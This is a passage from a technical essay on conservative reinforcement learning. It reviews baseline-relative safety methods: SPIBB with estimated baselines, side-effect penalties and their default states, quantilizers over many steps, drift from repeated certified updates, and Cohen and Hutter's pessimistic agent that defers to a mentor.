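A defender of maximin can reply, as the four-option table showed, that a policy can beat a harmful baseline and still do harm. The reply is stronger when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose a chemical plant's control policy has a 1 percent chance of causing an explosion each year, and a new policy has a 0.9 percent chance. The new policy is an improvement and would pass a perfect test against the old one, but over 30 years it lowers the chance of an explosion only from about 26 percent to 24 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the old policy as its baseline could even raise the yearly chance to 10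 percent without exceeding its cost bound.

The defender would set an absolute limit on risk, such as 1 in 100,000 per year, and close the plant if no policy met it. She could add that relative tests favour careless firms, because a worse present policy is easier to beat.

The defender is right about the plant, because a floor requires a harm that people can name and measure, and an explosion is one. If people are unsure about the reward itself, they have no agreed zero from which to measure the floor. Maximin has the same reference-point problem. A floor also requires an option that meets it. Switching the system off may be that option for a plant, which is fairly safe when idle, but not for an insulin pump, which the patient needs running.

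For harms that people can name, it makes sense to apply the floor first and compare only the policies that meet it with the baseline. If the baseline doesn't meet the floor, its owners need a different baseline.

### Estimating a baseline from records

SPIBB requires the probability that the baseline takes each action, which human demonstrators can't supply. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimate these probabilities by counting actions in the recorded data. If doctors gave a drug on 30 of 40 recorded visits to a state, the estimate is 75 percent.

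Suppose a method guarantees a loss of at most ζ with probability 1 − δ when it knows the baseline. With an estimated baseline, the theorem allows a loss of up to

ζ + 2R_max / (1 − γ) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2n )

with probability 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here *n* is the number of trajectories and δ′ allows for errors in the estimate. The factor in front of the square root is the largest possible difference between two returns, so the added term is uninformative until the square root falls below 1. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ′ = 0.05, that takes more than 156 trajectories. Reducing the term to a tenth of the possible difference takes about 15,600.

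No setting of the algorithm removes this term. Simão and colleagues point out that otherwise someone could take an empty dataset, pretend an optimal policy produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy. Their proof is somewhat informal, because they apply the original guarantee to the estimated baseline as though that baseline didn't depend on the data.

They tested the idea on the simulated helicopter, with 1,000 datasets of each size. A neural network learned to copy the baseline from the records.

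| Method | Average score, 3,000 steps | Runs that beat the baseline | Average score, 10,000 steps | Runs that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | – | 2.27 | – |
| Copy of the baseline | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, copy | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Budget method, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
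| Budget method, copy | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Deep Q-network, no baseline | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

With 10,000 steps, not knowing the baseline hurts performance only slightly. With 3,000, SPIBB fails to beat the true baseline in about two runs out of five. A cruder copy of the baseline, which counted similar states, scored only 1.26 with 10,000 steps, but the budget method averaged 3.45 when it used that copy. The method is guaranteed only to do no worse than the copy, so the guarantee doesn't explain the much higher score.

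### What counts as doing nothing

Doing nothing can mean several things as a baseline, even though it seems to need no estimating. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how each meaning can give an agent bad incentives. The agent in the paper earns its task reward minus a penalty for side effects. The penalty grows with the distance between the current state and a default state. This distance can be measured, for example, by how many other states have become harder to reach.

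| Default state | Bad incentive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Prevent changes that others cause | The agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| The state if the agent had done nothing from the start | Undo its own work after collecting the reward | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, then puts it back |
| The state if the agent had done nothing for the latest step | Ignore the delayed effects of earlier actions | The agent leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

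On the sushi belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, where 1 is the desired behaviour. A penalty for reachability lost from the starting state lowered the score to 0. On the vase belt, the agent scored 0.98 without a penalty, but five of the eight penalties whose baseline was doing nothing from the start led it to put the vase back. So penalising an agent relative to a baseline can cause harm in tasks it handles well without a penalty.

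The 2018 paper favours the step-by-step default, with a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommends running the default from the start instead, because of the door example. The agent has to open the door to go to the shop, so it can't avoid the penalty for the vase that is forecast to break. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

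The 2020 method rewards an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but only as far as they would have been achievable by default. If the agent needs *n* steps to reach some goal and would have needed *n*′ from the default state, it earns γ raised to the larger of *n* and *n*′. The diner eats the sushi by default, so saving the dish earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the default policy, so it gives the agent no reason to interfere.

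The agent may again have an incentive to undo its own work, though, because in deterministic environments this method gives the same incentives as the earlier reachability penalty. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both reverse an effect of the agent's own action. We want the agent to do only the first, but distance from a default can't distinguish them.

Doing nothing can also be a disastrous default. In a car on a winding road, it leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent then wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better default, but it is hard to define this kind of default in a way that works for every task. The 2020 paper leaves the choice open and says that the default represents what would happen anyway, "rather than a safe course of action".

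### How a bound weakens over many steps

Even a good baseline protects less when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires one particular choice at each of 20 steps, and the baseline makes each of those choices half the time. It then causes the disaster once in 2²⁰ runs, or about one in a million. If those choices score highest on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each step always makes them and so always causes the disaster. Each choice is only twice as likely as under the baseline, but over 20 steps those factors of two multiply to make the disaster about a million times as likely.

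A quantilizer that ranks whole plans and samples from the best half causes the disaster at most about twice in a million runs. But it must draw those plans from the baseline and predict how each will turn out before taking the first step. In an unpredictable environment, each plan must also specify an action for every situation that might arise. The tighter bound also leaves less room to improve on the baseline. To get the same total bound by quantilizing each step, a designer would have to set q to about 0.97, which discards only the worst 3 percent of choices each time.

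Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal policy avoids listing plans by assuming that hidden harm depends on the agent's state and adds up over time. It maximizes

average proxy reward − η × largest ratio

The ratio is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in a state divided by the baseline's share, and η (eta) is an upper limit on the hidden harm the baseline might do on average. If the disaster has its own state, a policy that always causes it has a ratio of about a million, so the formula subtracts about a million times η.

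*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time. The calculation requires a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, and it doesn't account for harm from a combination of steps unless the state records those steps.

### Certified updates that add up

The same multiplication happens when designers keep replacing the baseline. Suppose the helpdesk approves any update that raises the dismissal rate by no more than 5 percent of its previous value, because it regards a change that small as noise. The first update raises the rate from 1 percent of customers to 1.05 percent, or one extra dismissal per 2,000 customers. If each later update also raises the rate by 5 percent, the helpdesk approves them all, and the rate reaches 11.5 percent after 50 updates and 100 percent after 95.

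Comparing each policy with the original staff would expose the drift. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first update's effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the helpdesk would need to audit about 640,000 tickets from each policy. By the fifteenth update the rate has doubled, and auditing about 2,000 tickets from each is enough.

A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Its records go out of date, and a policy that has improved a lot may no longer resemble it enough for importance weighting to work. The helpdesk can then re-anchor, which means making the current policy its new baseline. If it first checks the actual outcomes for a fresh sample of customers, the new baseline is supported by its own evidence, and the policy can safely move much further in total.

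Re-anchoring without such an audit makes the last checkpoint the baseline. This has the same flaw as the step-by-step default in the door example, because harm already under way becomes part of the standard. Audits can still miss harm that takes longer to appear than the time between updates, so it's worth keeping the comparison with the first baseline too.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case reasoning with a baseline. Their agent has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, it does the following:

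1. Rank the possible models of the world by their probability given everything so far, and keep the most probable until they cover more than a share β of the total.
2. Find the policy with the best worst-case return over those models.
3. Draw one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate the return that this mentor would get in this world.
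4. Let the mentor act if that return exceeds the worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case return is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

An ordinary maximin planner has no guidance when every option might be worthless, whereas this agent asks for help.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program can recognize within set limits on computation. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

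1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model, and c_E × w(μ) is the prior probability of a variant in which all rewards stop forever once E happens. Until then, the variant fits the records as well as the true model does. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the variant in its set, so causing E has a worst-case return of zero. Similar hypotheses, in which everything changes after an unprecedented event, made imitators unreliable in the argument by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues. Here they make the agent careful without anyone having to describe the event in advance or penalize it in the reward.

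The required pessimism can be extreme. If the variant's prior probability is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which should raise the probability of the true model.

They also prove that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2 and the mentor picks between them by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

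These results assume that the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. People also have to trust the mentor, because the theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does. Once the mentor has caused an accident, the guarantee no longer covers that event. A second accident counts as a new event, but this new event may have a lower prior probability, which weakens the bound. The theorem applies to good events as well, so a very pessimistic agent would probably not try a new cure until the mentor had.

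Computing the agent's policy is feasible only for very simple classes of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, so a mentor can't use them to predict how many questions the agent will ask before it can act without help.
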